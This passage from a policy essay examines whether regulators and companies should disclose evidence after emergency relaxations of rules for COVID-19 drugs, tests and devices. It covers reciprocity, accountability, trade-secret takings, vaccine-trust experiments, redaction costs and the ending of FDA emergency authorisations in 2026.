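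That reply makes it harder to justify imposing the duty late. If the relaxation was an exchange, each side had to know the terms when it agreed, and a government that adds a term after the company has delivered is changing the bargain unilaterally. Reciprocity therefore strongly supports a duty announced at the start but gives rather weak support to one added later.

The immunity also covers more than emergency products. It can protect an approved drug that falls within the declaration, so remdesivir's maker kept its immunity when the FDA approved the drug in October 2020. If the duty to disclose arises because patients lost the right to sue, makers of covered approved products owe disclosure too. Makers of unreviewed antibody tests had a weaker claim to immunity, because the act generally protects products that the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised. Patients could probably sue some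 of the companies that had been checked least, so substitution is the better argument for disclosure about those tests.

Immunity alone can't create a duty to disclose. It protects volunteers who give vaccinations as well as manufacturers, and few people would say the volunteers owe the public a report. The manufacturer's duty comes from both having immunity and earning money from the product.

Because patients lost the chance to sue, such a company would fairly owe them some of the information that lawsuits would have revealed. Lawyers in the Irish Pandemrix case obtained GSK's internal safety reports, which ordinary approval would not have made public. Reciprocity can therefore support a surplus duty that covers a company's safety reports as well as its trials. It does not justify demanding manufacturing secrets that would not help a patient understand an injury.

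### Accountability

The accountability argument concerns officials more than companies. Legislatures write safety rules on the public's behalf, but in an emergency officials decide, largely on their own judgement, that circumstances justify setting a rule aside. They may have no time to explain the decision properly, or good reason to withhold some details. Once the emergency eases, they have time and often no longer need to withhold those details, so they should then explain the decision.

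Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, developed a demanding version of this idea for violent crises such as terrorist attacks. In his model, officials who face a grave threat may break the law if they believe they must, provided they openly admit what they are doing. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to approve the action or hold the officials accountable. Because officials can't know in advance what the public will decide, they have a reason not to break the law lightly.

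Gross's model fits an EUA badly because an EUA doesn't break the law. The model fits enforcement discretion somewhat better, because the FDA openly let companies sell antibody tests without the required permission. But to judge that policy, the public also needed to know how well the tests worked. Shuren and Stenzel's article criticising their own policy came close to the account Gross has in mind, but they wrote it voluntarily.

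In *Necessary but Illegitimate*, Mokrosinska (2022) argues that necessity can never give a democratic government authority in advance to override its basic principles. At most, the community may later conclude that, all things considered, it does not regret what the government did. She calls this vindication, borrowing the term from the philosopher David Owen. Her main examples are British cabinet minutes on the Iraq war and Poland's part in the CIA's secret prisons, which raise much graver questions than a missing notification for a breathing app. Most people would accept that Congress can write exceptions to its device rules. But vindication is useful for small rules too, because citizens can't tell whether they regret a relaxation if nobody tells them how it turned out.

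Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, is more willing to let officials keep secrets. In *Democratic Secrecy* (2004), he addresses the problem that some policies fail if officials reveal them, but citizens can't hold anyone to account for a policy they don't know about. His answer, which Mokrosinska quotes, is "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy". Officials may withhold a policy's contents if they admit they are doing so and explain why, so that citizens can debate whether the secrecy is necessary.

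Admitting that a secret exists works particularly well when the secret is temporary, because officials can also announce when it will end. To meet Thompson's standard, NHSX would have had to say in March 2020 that it was withholding the Data Store contracts, and why. Giving a release date would have spared Foxglove and openDemocracy much of their ten-week effort.

*People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* suggests that Thompson implicitly relies on hypothetical consent, since he says citizens might well agree to some of these policies if they had the chance. When officials disclose a policy later, they give citizens that chance. Citizens may reject the policy, in which case the officials were wrong about what people would accept.

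#### The notice duty in human rights law

International law already contains a duty of this kind. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, lets a state suspend, or "derogate from", some of its obligations in a public emergency. Article 4(3) requires the state to inform the other parties immediately, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why. The state must send a second notice on the date it ends the suspension.

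The UN Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the treaty, explained what this meant for the pandemic in its *Statement on derogations from the Covenant in connection with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). A notice must contain full information about the measures, a clear explanation of the reasons for them, and complete copies of any new laws. A state that extends its emergency must send another notice. The Committee considers prompt notice essential to its own work and to monitoring by other states and interested groups.

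Many governments ignored this. The CCPR Centre, an organisation that promotes the treaty, counted almost 80 countries that had declared states of emergency, only 18 of which had sent a notice. The other 60 or so did not necessarily break the treaty, because a country can declare an emergency without suspending any of its obligations under it. But the Committee had learned that several states had taken measures that seriously affected those obligations without telling anyone, and it urged them to send their notices at once. The Dutch Treaty Database lists a communication from Argentina under the date 1 June 2020, more than two months after the country's lockdown began.

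Governments that relaxed their rules on tests and drugs were not derogating from the Covenant, so Article 4(3) did not apply to those decisions. It is still a useful model because it requires a state to explain itself when it starts using an emergency power and to give further notice when it stops. The CCPR Centre reasons that states claiming more flexibility should expect closer scrutiny. The model's main gap is that the final notice has to give only the end date, and need not report whether the measures worked.

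#### Lawful powers and late accounts

An FDA official could object that the agency has nothing to account for. Congress created the EUA power for emergencies, the agency used it in one, and auditors and congressional committees can already examine the decisions. On this view, demanding a special account treats a lawful act as suspicious.

The Covenant answers part of this, since it requires a state to explain even a lawful derogation. The American statute also leaves the important judgements to officials, and the courts will seldom review them. Mokrosinska notes that legal scholars worry about the same discretion in constitutional emergency clauses, many of which set procedures for using special powers but let the executive decide what counts as an emergency. Auditors help, but they can't examine every product, and the GAO itself concluded that the FDA should publish its reviews.

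A more practical difficulty with asking for the account when the emergency is over is that the end may be hard to identify. In Just Security's *Emergency Powers in the Time of Coronavirus…and Beyond* (2020), Gross warned that governments rarely give up all their emergency measures after a crisis. They get used to working with fewer restraints, and they treat what they did last time as the starting point for the next emergency. His American example is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. Presidents have used it ever since, and in March 2020 President Trump used it to make General Motors build ventilators. The duty to disclose therefore needs a date, because an official who promises to explain everything when the emergency ends may never have to do it.

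Accountability supports a modest amount of disclosure. Officials should publish the evidence they relied on and how they judged it. For a drug, this is roughly the review document that parity already requires. They should also explain why they departed from the ordinary process instead of waiting for it. Parity doesn't require that explanation, since an ordinary approval involves no such departure. Accountability justifies disclosing a company's own files only where officials can't give an honest account without them.

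Officials have little reason to complain if a legislature imposes this duty after they have acted. Someone who used public power properly loses only the time it takes to explain it. Announcing the duty beforehand is still better because it can change what officials do. The philosopher David Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that officials are most likely to choose policies that could survive publicity if they expect to face it.

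A promise of later scrutiny may also make the public more willing to let officials act. *Democracy, Transparency, and Secrecy in Crisis*, a study of military mobilisation, cites Colaresi's 2014 finding that states with retrospective oversight have more support for military action and more success in crises. This is only suggestive for health regulators, because countries with strong oversight differ from others in many ways and moving troops is very different from authorising a test.

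### Changing the terms for companies

Companies can object that a duty imposed later is unfair. Suppose a small firm released a mental health app in 2020, when the FDA required nothing from it. The firm might have tested the app more carefully, or never released it, if it had known it would have to publish its data. If the government demands the data now, it attaches a new consequence to a choice the firm can't change.

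This is a serious objection to imposing a duty on a firm that has already stopped selling, but it is much weaker where the firm still relies on an emergency permission. The law lets the FDA revise the conditions of an EUA, and a company that dislikes the new conditions can stop selling. The FDA did something similar in May 2020, when it began to require EUA applications from companies whose antibody tests were already on the market. The companies had to report to the agency rather than the public, but the change affected their business far more than posting a validation study would have.

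The objection also applies only to companies that relied on the old terms. The FDA could not credibly say that it would have authorised fewer products if it had known that people would read its memos.

### Trade secrets as property

American companies also have a constitutional argument. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without paying for it, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental data on its pesticides in order to sell them. Congress then changed the law to let the agency disclose much of this data and use it to assess rivals' products.

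The Court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed over each piece of data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said about secrecy | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | It gave no guarantee | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | It guaranteed secrecy for data the company marked as trade secrets | Yes, if Monsanto did not receive adequate compensation |
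| After 30 September 1978 | It openly allowed disclosure | No |

For data submitted after September 1978, the Court reasoned that Monsanto knew the conditions and accepted them in return for permission to sell. A disclosure duty announced before companies apply for an EUA would put them in the same position. In a 2015 case about raisin growers, the Court limited this reasoning to companies that receive a special government benefit, and held that selling raisins is not one. Permission to sell a drug that has not passed ordinary review looks much more like a special benefit than permission to sell raisins does.

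Companies that applied in 2020 have a better case. Under FDA regulations, the agency will not release trade secrets or confidential commercial information, so these companies could compare themselves to Monsanto between 1972 and 1978. Since Congress amended the EUA statute in December 2022, applicants have had clear warning that summaries of their data could be released, but no clear warning about full data sets.

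Monsanto's property included safety data, so supporters of disclosure can't argue that such data are never trade secrets. They can argue that the ruling allows disclosure if the government pays for what it takes, and that the amount would depend on how much the secret was still worth. The validation study of an antibody test that nobody sells any more is probably worth very little to a competitor. A vaccine's manufacturing process may be very valuable, but patients have little use for it. Regulators can also black out the few commercially important passages, as the EMA's experience shows.

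### Asking more of emergency products

The last objection applies no matter when the government announces the duty. It seems odd to demand more information about a product because it arrived in an emergency. Wu and colleagues found that the makers of many AI devices with ordinary permission disclose very little. If the armband's maker must publish a follow-up study, it would be fair to ask those makers for one too. An extra duty would also burden the companies that came forward when the government needed them, but not competitors that waited for ordinary clearance.

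There is a good case for requiring extra disclosure about drugs released on emergency evidence. Patients who take them face more uncertainty than they would after ordinary review, and the disclosure helps make up the difference. The case is less convincing for software, because ordinary review often requires little clinical evidence. Comparing emergency and ordinary review of software may show that the ordinary rules are too weak, but it doesn't show why only emergency products should have to meet better ones.

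A government could remove most of the oddity by requiring extra disclosure only while a company sells on emergency evidence, before its product has passed ordinary review. After that, the ordinary rules would apply. The competitor that waited would have gone through the full review before selling, so both companies would then owe the same disclosure. Officials would still have to explain the original emergency decision, because the later approval doesn't show whether that decision was sound when they made it.

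### Who would owe what

The arguments support different duties, on different people.

| Argument | Amount of disclosure | Who owes it | If announced at the start | If imposed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution, after a lighter review | Parity, plus any postponed study | The regulator for its review, the maker for the study | Strong | Strong while people still use the product |
| Substitution, with no review | Surplus: what a reviewer would have seen | The maker, or whoever shared and received the data | Strong | Strong while people still use the product |
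| Reciprocity | Surplus, mainly safety reports and publicly funded research | Companies that profited, especially with immunity | Strong | Weak |
| Accountability | Parity, plus reasons for not waiting | Officials | Strong | Strong |

A government that wants to impose a surplus duty on companies should therefore announce it before they apply. After that, its strongest case is for imposing the duty on companies that are still selling their products. For products no longer on sale, it can still require its own officials to publish their reviews and reasons, with trade secrets removed, even if the companies object to the new rule.

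The case for making Tiger Tech publish its armband study depends partly on whether the armband is still in use. The company agreed in 2021 to send its follow-up results to the FDA, and nobody told it that the public would see them. If schools still use the armband, the FDA could make publication a condition of keeping the authorisation. If the company has stopped selling it, a demand for the full study would be harder to defend, because few people remain to protect and the company could say that it had agreed only to report to the agency. But the FDA could still tell the public whether the study ever arrived, since that would reveal no trade secret and concerns the agency's enforcement of its own condition.

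## What disclosure costs and what it does to trust

A duty to disclose can be fair and still do more harm than good. People who read about an emergency vaccine's weaknesses may refuse it or misunderstand the figures. Companies may hold back useful products, and regulators may have less time for reviews because they have to redact documents. Researchers have tested the predictions about vaccine refusal fairly well but have hardly tested the others.

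### The emergency label

The words "emergency use" might put people off a vaccine before anyone discloses anything. Kreps, Prasad and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Associated With US Adults’ Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, tested this in July 2020, five months before the first COVID-19 vaccine was available in the US. They showed each of 1,971 US adults five pairs of hypothetical vaccines and asked them to choose one from each pair, or neither. The vaccines varied at random in seven ways, including how well they worked, who recommended them, and whether the FDA had granted emergency use authorization or full approval.

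An EUA lowered the chance that someone would choose a vaccine by 3 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 4) and the share who said they would probably take it by 2 points. Effectiveness and country of origin mattered much more. People were 16 points more likely to choose a vaccine that was 90 per cent effective than one that was 50 per cent effective, and 13 points less likely to choose a Chinese vaccine than an American one.

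The survey probably understates the effect of the label, because it presented each vaccine's effectiveness as a known fact. One good reason to hesitate over a vaccine under an EUA is that its effectiveness is less certain. Ruth Faden, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out at the National Academies workshop that health officials were calling the vaccines safe and effective while the FDA was saying it did not yet know enough for full approval.

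The FDA gave Pfizer's vaccine full approval on 23 August 2021. Bailey and Wilson (2022), in *Vaccine Uptake in the US After Full Food and Drug Administration Approval*, compared vaccinations over the next two and a half weeks with an estimate of what would have happened without approval, based on the earlier American trend and on vaccinations in Britain. First doses were 16 per cent below the estimate, while doses that completed a course were 77 per cent above it. Approval may have reassured people who had stopped halfway, but some of the increase could have come from people who had started in early August, because a second Pfizer dose was due three weeks after the first. Either way, there is no sign that many unvaccinated people had been waiting for the FDA to finish its ordinary review.

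### Candour about a vaccine's faults

In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested the effects of openness in preregistered experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague reassurance about a vaccine, and others read specific information, either favourable or unfavourable. The unfavourable information made people less willing to be vaccinated but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it reduced their trust and made them more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

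Petersen thinks openness about side effects is worth the lost vaccinations. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, he described the hesitancy that openness causes as "reason-based", which means officials can still answer it. He also argued that openness builds the long-term trust governments will need for the next vaccination round or crisis.

This assumes that people who trust more will later accept more. The two do go together in surveys, but Wingen, Posten and Dohle (2025), in *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, doubted that one causes the other. They showed German participants ten real statements by scientists about COVID-19. For one group, eight of the statements had turned out to be right; for the other, only two had. In the first experiment, the first group rated their trust in scientists at 5.0 on a seven-point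 scale and the second group at 4.3. Yet across three experiments with 3,761 people, the extra trust did not make participants more willing to be vaccinated.

That weakens Petersen's argument without refuting it. Reading ten statements on a screen may change how someone feels only briefly, whereas Petersen meant trust that builds over years. Nobody has shown that this long-term trust increases vaccination either, so a government should not count on recovering lost vaccinations.

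The loss may also be avoidable. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, rewrote a persuasive message from the National Health Service as a balanced one that gave the vaccines' benefits, side effects and uncertainties and corrected common misconceptions. They tested the messages in April 2021 on 2,928 unvaccinated British adults, some of whom read a third version. Readers of the balanced message rated its trustworthiness 5.39 out of 7, and readers of the persuasive one rated theirs 5.28, a difference small enough to be chance (*d* = 0.08, where 0.2 counts as small). The two groups were equally willing to be vaccinated.

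The averages combine groups that reacted differently. People who already doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced message more than the persuasive one and argued with it less. Only the participants keenest on the vaccines, about 14 per cent of the sample, trusted the balanced message slightly less.

Another problem with emergency products is that early figures often get worse. Stedtnitz and colleagues gave people estimates of a vaccine's safety and effectiveness, with or without the uncertainty around them, and later gave them an update that was worse but still within the stated range. Stating the uncertainty at the start did not significantly reduce people's confidence or their willingness to be vaccinated, and it softened the effect of the later bad news. This experiment, the closest to an EUA, supports telling people early how much the estimates could change.

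*Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news raises trust and openness about bad news lowers it, because the public has an idealised picture of science. It proposes teaching people that scientists make mistakes. The argument fits some scandals, but Petersen and colleagues tested openness about bad news directly and found that it raised trust in health authorities.

But officials can lose trust when they express doubt that the evidence does not support. In 2025 the CDC changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism, although a large body of research had found none. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, researchers showed 2,989 American adults the old text, the new text or neither. Those who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to have them and trusted the CDC less. Robert Böhm, who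 led the study, recommends in a summary from LISAvienna that officials who state an uncertainty should also explain the overall state of research and give clear advice. So a regulator that publishes a weak early signal needs to explain how weak the evidence is.

Official silence also does harm, although the evidence for this is weaker. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 Germans who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Of these, 265 said that scientists' and politicians' statements had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61 per cent of this group felt that key information was missing. People who dislike a vaccine may blame the communication afterwards, so this does not prove that fuller information would have persuaded them. In *Effect of information provision on parental intention toward COVID-19 vaccination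 for children*, evidence about the vaccine raised the share of parents who trusted such information by only one percentage point, from 20.3 per cent.

*Operationalizing transparency regarding the use of health data for research* describes a telephone survey of 366 adults in Quebec. More than half did not know that researchers might use their health data, and 76 per cent said that access to information about it would increase their trust. They were predicting their own reactions, which people do rather badly. They might also feel differently if they learned that a company had received their data, since they trusted private researchers less than public ones.

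All the experiments tested short messages, which read very differently from a review document or a million-page file. They also concerned vaccines, where a drop in acceptance usually leads to more deaths. For hydroxychloroquine or Laredo's antibody test, a drop in acceptance would have been the main benefit of publishing the evidence. A regulator cannot be sure in advance which kind of product it has, so it has a reason to publish by rule instead of deciding each time whether publishing will help.

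### A safety report without a denominator

The best-known misreading involved the Pfizer file. In November 2021, in one of the first batches, the FDA released the company's report on suspected side effects up to 28 February 2021. It covered 42,086 cases, of which 1,223 had ended in death. Many people online took these as deaths that the vaccine had caused. Dividing the deaths by the cases gives about 3 per cent, which would be a very high death rate for a vaccine.

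But the 42,086 were people for whom someone had reported a problem. To calculate a rate, a reader would need the number of people vaccinated. The closest figure in the report was the number of doses Pfizer had shipped, which the FDA had redacted as a commercial secret. A version released the following spring put that number at about 126 million, which works out to roughly one reported death for every 100,000 doses shipped.

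Even this figure is not the vaccine's death rate, because some shipped doses were still in freezers, many people had received two doses, and doctors do not report every death. Many of those who died would also have died without the vaccine. If 1 per cent of a million people normally die each year, about 190 will die in any given week, including the week after a placebo injection. Investigators therefore compare the number of deaths with the number they would expect anyway, or compare vaccinated people with similar unvaccinated people.

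The figures on pregnancy misled people even more badly. The report covered 270 pregnancies, with twins counted separately in the outcomes.

| Outcome in Pfizer's report | Number |
|---|---|
| None given | 238 |
| Still pending | 5 |
| Miscarriage, or death before or soon after birth | 28 |
| Normal | 1 |

Some websites left out the first two rows and announced that 28 of 29 pregnancies, or 97 per cent, had ended in a death. Vaccination had begun in December, less than three months before the report's cut-off date. By then, a woman vaccinated early in pregnancy could have miscarried but could not have carried a baby to term. People are also more likely to contact a drug company about a miscarriage than about a healthy pregnancy. Later studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated women found no increase in miscarriage.

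A nine-page appendix listed more than 1,200 medical conditions that Pfizer was watching for, whether or not anyone had reported them. People shared it as if it were a list of the vaccine's side effects.

Pfizer did warn in the report that such cases do not show what caused an event, but the warning didn't help people who saw only a photograph of the appendix. A heading on each page, such as "conditions we checked for", would have appeared in the photograph. The FDA could also have left the number of doses visible and added a cover page giving the expected number of deaths and explaining why so few births appeared. One person could have written that page in a day. Some people would have spread the false version anyway, but a worried reader who looked up the original would have found the explanation there.

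Private correspondence is even easier to misread. Bangor University's *Why being open about science can make people trust it less* describes the theft of thousands of emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia in 2009. Some readers thought the emails revealed a cover-up, but several inquiries found ordinary scientific work and no wrongdoing. The comparison is imperfect because hackers chose what to release, but it still counts against the Canadian critics' proposal to publish letters between companies and regulators, unless someone explains what the letters are about.

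### Do companies stay away?

No study seems to have measured whether disclosure rules stop companies from offering emergency products. The available evidence is indirect and rather thin.

The EMA released the first clinical reports under its 2014 policy in October 2016. It recommended 81 medicines for approval that year, 92 in 2017 and 84 in 2018, when it suspended the policy. These figures show no obvious sign that companies avoided Europe. But companies decide to develop a drug many years before they apply, and they would give up a lot of money by avoiding the European market. A small firm with an emergency test for a disease that may soon disappear would give up much less.

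We can learn even less from the FDA's own change in November 2020, because demand for COVID-19 products was so high that it would have hidden a modest deterrent effect. Peter Lurie of the Center for Science in the Public Interest said at the National Academies workshop that outsiders do not know what the agency turned down. They know even less about products that companies never submitted.

At the end of that workshop, the chairman asked the planning committee about the downside of sharing information. According to the published account, Margaret Hamburg, a former FDA commissioner, said that some proprietary information should go only to regulators. Julie Gerberding, of the drug company Merck, worried about organisations that gave results to the media before the FDA had finished reviewing them. Neither is reported as saying that companies would stop applying. Gerberding also praised the FDA's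 guidance on vaccines for reducing companies' uncertainty, which suggests that firms can accept demanding rules if they know them early.

Murray Lumpkin told the workshop that the EMA and other agencies that share their documents had become the preferred source for the World Health Organization and for regulators with few resources. A company that wants to sell in poorer countries may therefore benefit if the EMA publishes its assessment.

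Deterrence is also sometimes welcome. In 2020, the FDA's demand for validation data reduced the number of antibody tests on the market. Sellers had to report that data only to the regulator, but a duty to publish would probably have a similar effect, driving away the sellers with the worst evidence first.

More worryingly, a company that stays in the market may decide not to study its product if it must publish whatever it finds, especially if patients cannot sue it for failing to do the research. A duty that covered only existing results would reward the maker of an app for never running a trial. The remedy is to require companies to run the study as well as publish it. The FDA required a study for the Tiger Tech armband, but not its publication.

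### Minutes per page

Redaction takes very little work for short documents and a great deal for whole files. The FDA's experience with Pfizer allows a rough estimate of the workload. If all 24 people eventually hired for the disclosure branch had worked on nothing else for 160 hours a month, they would have had just under three minutes per page to release 80,000 pages a month, or about four minutes per page to release 55,000. The original ten people would have had little more than one minute per page at 80,000 pages a month.

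These figures depend on how many people did the work, and many pages of data tables need only a glance. Still, at one to four minutes a page, the 1.2 million pages of the licence file would take one person roughly 10 to 40 years. A 50-page review, at four minutes a page, would take an afternoon, or about four days if arguments with the company made the work ten times slower.

Disclosure would be manageable for devices too. By October 2021 the FDA had authorised 1,749 COVID-19 devices, since a single EUA can cover many. At the same speed, one person could have published a ten-page summary of the evidence for each in about seven months if the summaries already existed, but writing them would have taken far more work.

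Disclosure takes up reviewers' time, and reviewers are scarce in an emergency. Patrizia Cavazzoni told the workshop that applications to begin drug trials had risen by 43 per cent at her centre, and requests for formal meetings by 26 per cent, with no extra staff. A reviewer who spends an hour arguing with a company about a redaction has an hour less for the next application. Clerks and lawyers can do most of the redaction, but only someone who knows the science can explain a table to the public.

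### Finding one volunteer among thousands

Trial records can identify people even after their names are removed. A trial with 44,000 volunteers at 150 hospitals would have an average of about 290 at each, about 145 of them women. If their ages were spread evenly between 16 and 85, there would be about two women of each age. A neighbour who knew that a 52-year-old woman had joined the trial at one of these hospitals could narrow the records down to about two. If he also knew which day she was taken to hospital, he could probably pick out hers and read her whole medical history.

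Volunteers who fall seriously ill are most at risk of being identified from their records, since newspapers may have reported their illness. Their records are also the ones outside researchers most want to see.

The usual remedy is to make the details less exact until each person resembles enough others:

1. Replace exact ages with bands. Ten-year bands would put the woman in a group of about 21, so that a guess would be right one time in 21.
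2. Replace the hospital with a country or region, which makes the group much larger.
3. Move all of one person's dates by the same random number of days. Researchers can still see that a symptom began nine days after a dose, but a neighbour cannot match it to the day of the ambulance.
4. Remove or rewrite the doctor's description of unusual cases.

The EMA's guidance suggests a maximum re-identification risk of 0.09 for published reports, which corresponds to a group of about 11 people. In the example, five-year bands at a single hospital would put the risk slightly above that limit, while ten-year bands would meet it.

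All of this makes the data less useful. A researcher looking for a side effect in men under 20 cannot find it in an age band of 16 to 25. Moving dates hides whether illnesses came from one vaccine batch or coincided with a local outbreak. For rare harms, there may be no version of the data that is both safe to post online and detailed enough to answer the question.

### Cheaper ways to disclose

Most of these drawbacks come from publishing documents written for other readers. A company could put manufacturing secrets and individual cases in separate annexes from the start, and a regulator could do the same in its reviews. The main text could then go online almost unchanged. Authors might become more guarded, though the FDA's reviewers of new drugs already write for publication.

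A fixed delay would replace the FDA's bargaining with companies over what to publish. If a company had ten days to mark its secrets and the FDA published the review on the eleventh, the company would gain less from stalling. Longer delays make sense for commercially sensitive material that patients do not need, but not for safety reports, because most doses of an emergency product may be given within a few months, as happened with Pandemrix.

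Summaries should come first, since they are cheap to produce and most readers will read nothing else. State health officials told the workshop that their work began when the FDA posted an EUA, because people then asked them which racial groups had taken part in the trials and what the drug did in pregnancy. One good format is the fact box, a small table that sets out benefits and harms alongside those in a control group, as described in *How Communicating Vaccine Benefits and Harms in Fact Boxes Affects Risk Perceptions*. Pfizer's list of cases lacked that comparison. A fact box is unlikely to change many decisions. In *Infographics on risks associated with COVID-19*, a chart of benefits and risks led Germans to see the AstraZeneca vaccine as less dangerous but did not make them more willing to have it.

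The full documents still have to follow, or readers must take the summary on trust. Controlled access is the safest way to share individual volunteers' records. Researchers apply with a plan, analyse the data on a secure computer and take away only the results, much as they do with British patients' records through OpenSAFELY. They can then study exact ages and dates without publishing details that neighbours might recognise. The weakness is that somebody has to decide who gets access. An independent panel should do this, because a company that can refuse requests, as Pfizer could, may turn away a researcher who would have found its mistake.

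## Ending the emergency permissions and rewriting the rules, 2022 to December 2026

A regulator can most easily add a disclosure condition to an emergency permission while the permission is still in force. In the United States, the last emergency use authorisations (EUAs) for COVID-19 devices, including tests, lapse on 26 December 2026. The FDA has been preparing for this since December 2021, when it issued draft transition plans. Officials in Washington, London and Brussels have changed some of the rules for the next emergency. Britain has added several duties to publish contracts, but duties to publish evidence about tests and devices have hardly changed.

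### How a temporary permission closes

In March 2023 the FDA published two final guidances on ending the emergency permissions gradually, one for devices sold under enforcement discretion and one for devices with EUAs. If it had withdrawn every permission at once, hospitals would have had to switch off equipment that patients were using. The guidances' recommendations are not binding, but a company that ignored them risked selling an illegal product once its permission ended.

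Enforcement discretion ended first, because the policies in the first guidance were tied to the public health emergency, which expired on 11 May 2023. The FDA then gave manufacturers 180 days, in three stages, to return to the ordinary rules.

1. From 11 May, makers were to report injuries and malfunctions in the ordinary way.
2. From 9 August, they were also to register with the agency, list their devices, and report corrections and removals.
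3. From 7 November, they needed ordinary permission, or at least an application that the FDA had accepted for review. With an accepted application, they could keep selling until the agency decided.

The second stage could have helped outsiders count the mental health apps, because the FDA's register of companies and devices is public. An app still on sale in August 2023 should have appeared there, but one that its maker withdrew in July could have left the market without ever being listed.

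The end of the public health emergency did not affect EUAs, which depend on separate declarations. The FDA promised 180 days' notice before ending those declarations. To keep selling a device, its maker has to apply for ordinary permission, and the FDA has to accept the application for review before the declaration ends. The agency then "does not intend to object" to further sales until it has decided on the application, according to its *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* (2026).

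The FDA also asked applicants for a plan for the devices already in use. The plan should estimate how many are in the United States and explain what the company would do about them if the FDA refused permission, including how it would tell hospitals and patients. The agency asked makers of ventilators and some other reusable life-supporting equipment to tell it early whether they would apply.

A company that does not want ordinary permission should stop distributing its device, but it does not have to collect every unit. Customers can use up disposable products such as masks. Reusable equipment can stay in use if the maker restores it to a version the FDA has already cleared or approved, or provides labelling that accurately describes the device and its legal status.

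That labelling is the main thing a departing company must give its users. A hospital would learn from it that the FDA never cleared the device, but not how well the device worked over several years of emergency use. Companies report the number of devices in use only to the FDA, and only if they apply. Nobody outside the agency knows that number for products like the Tiger Tech armband.

### The terminations of June 2026

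The EUA declarations outlasted the public health emergency by more than three years. On 29 June 2026 the health secretary determined that circumstances no longer justified them. The three device declarations, which cover tests, respirators and other devices, end 180 days after that determination, on 26 December (Rural Health Information Hub, *Public Inspection*, 2026). The declaration for drugs and biological products lasts until 29 June 2027, so drug companies have a full year (Rural Health Information Hub, *HHS*, 2026).

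The health department said it was ending the emergency authorizations because approved COVID-19 treatments are now widely available. Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026) adds that the department meant the transition periods to give companies enough time to seek full approval. The availability of treatments is a better reason to end authorizations for drugs than for devices, since an approved antiviral doesn't replace a test or a ventilator. The department may also have thought that enough ordinary tests and ventilators were on sale.

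The number of products this affects is hard to find. In August the FDA announced that the terminations would end the EUAs for devices "currently listed on this website", but gave no total. Counting the entries would not produce one, because an *umbrella* EUA covers every device of a certain type that meets its criteria, and the agency does not keep lists of the products under some of these umbrellas. The October 2021 count of 1,749 authorised devices is out of date, because many of their makers have since obtained ordinary permission, lost their EUA or stopped selling.

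From 27 December, the public will be able to look up which devices have ordinary permission. It will be harder to identify devices that are allowed to stay on sale while the FDA considers their applications. The agency mentions no public list of these devices in its account of the policy. A school that sees an armband advertised in January may have to ask the seller whether the FDA has accepted an application for review, and rely on the answer.

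### What the public learns when a product lapses

Section 564, the law on EUAs, requires a public notice with reasons when an authorisation ends. When the FDA revokes a single EUA, those reasons can be informative. For example, hospitals could learn from the 2020 Chembio revocation that a government laboratory had found the antibody test inaccurate. But when a declaration ends, every product under it loses its authorisation for the same reason, which is unrelated to whether the product worked.

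A company with a disappointing product can keep its EUA until December and never apply for clearance. The product will then leave the market in the same way as a good one whose maker saw no future demand. If the company applies and fails, the FDA does not normally publish the refusal. Nothing in section 564 requires the agency or the maker to publish a final summary of the evidence, the number of devices sold or the results of any follow-up study.

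Some information may become harder to find. The EUAs required the makers of the four machine-learning products to post their labels and fact sheets online. That requirement presumably ends with the authorisation, so a company could take down the page showing how often its alerts were right. Readers would then depend on the FDA's copies.

As of 5 December 2026, the FDA has three weeks before the deadline to revise the EUA and make publication of the armband's follow-up study a condition of keeping the authorization. This would achieve little now, because a company could refuse and lose only three weeks of sales. The agency would have had far more influence in 2022 or 2023.

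The FDA has until June 2027 to add conditions to the remaining drug EUAs, but it has less need to because it has published its reviews of emergency drugs since 2020. It does not routinely publish its reviews of emergency devices, whose EUAs end earlier.

### The 2025 guidance on unreviewed tests

On 23 September 2025, the FDA also settled how it will decide whether to allow unreviewed tests again, when it issued *Consideration of Enforcement Policies for In Vitro Diagnostic Tests* on the GAO's recommendation.

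The FDA intends to weigh how urgently people need tests, what harm false results could do, whether authorised tests are available, and what safeguards could reduce the risk. It notes that allowing antibody tests may be appropriate only "in rare cases", such as the Zika outbreak, when doctors needed to know whether a pregnant woman had recently been infected.

The possible safeguards include:

- experience, such as a maker's earlier success in getting a test authorised or cleared;
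- an evaluation of the test by a government programme;
- recommendations on how to validate the test and what to print on its label;
- the availability of a second test to confirm the result;
- a public statement by the maker that the FDA has not reviewed the test;
- an EUA request within a reasonable time.

Several of these would have made a difference in March 2020. A firm that had sold scar lotion would not have met the experience requirement. A maker that had to apply for an EUA would have known that the agency would see its data.

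The safeguards do much less to inform buyers. A buyer who learns that nobody has reviewed a test has reason to be careful, but she needs the makers' validation results to compare it with other unreviewed tests. In March 2020 the FDA asked makers of diagnostic kits to post their performance data online. The new list of safeguards omits this request, but it ends with "among others", so the agency could make it again.

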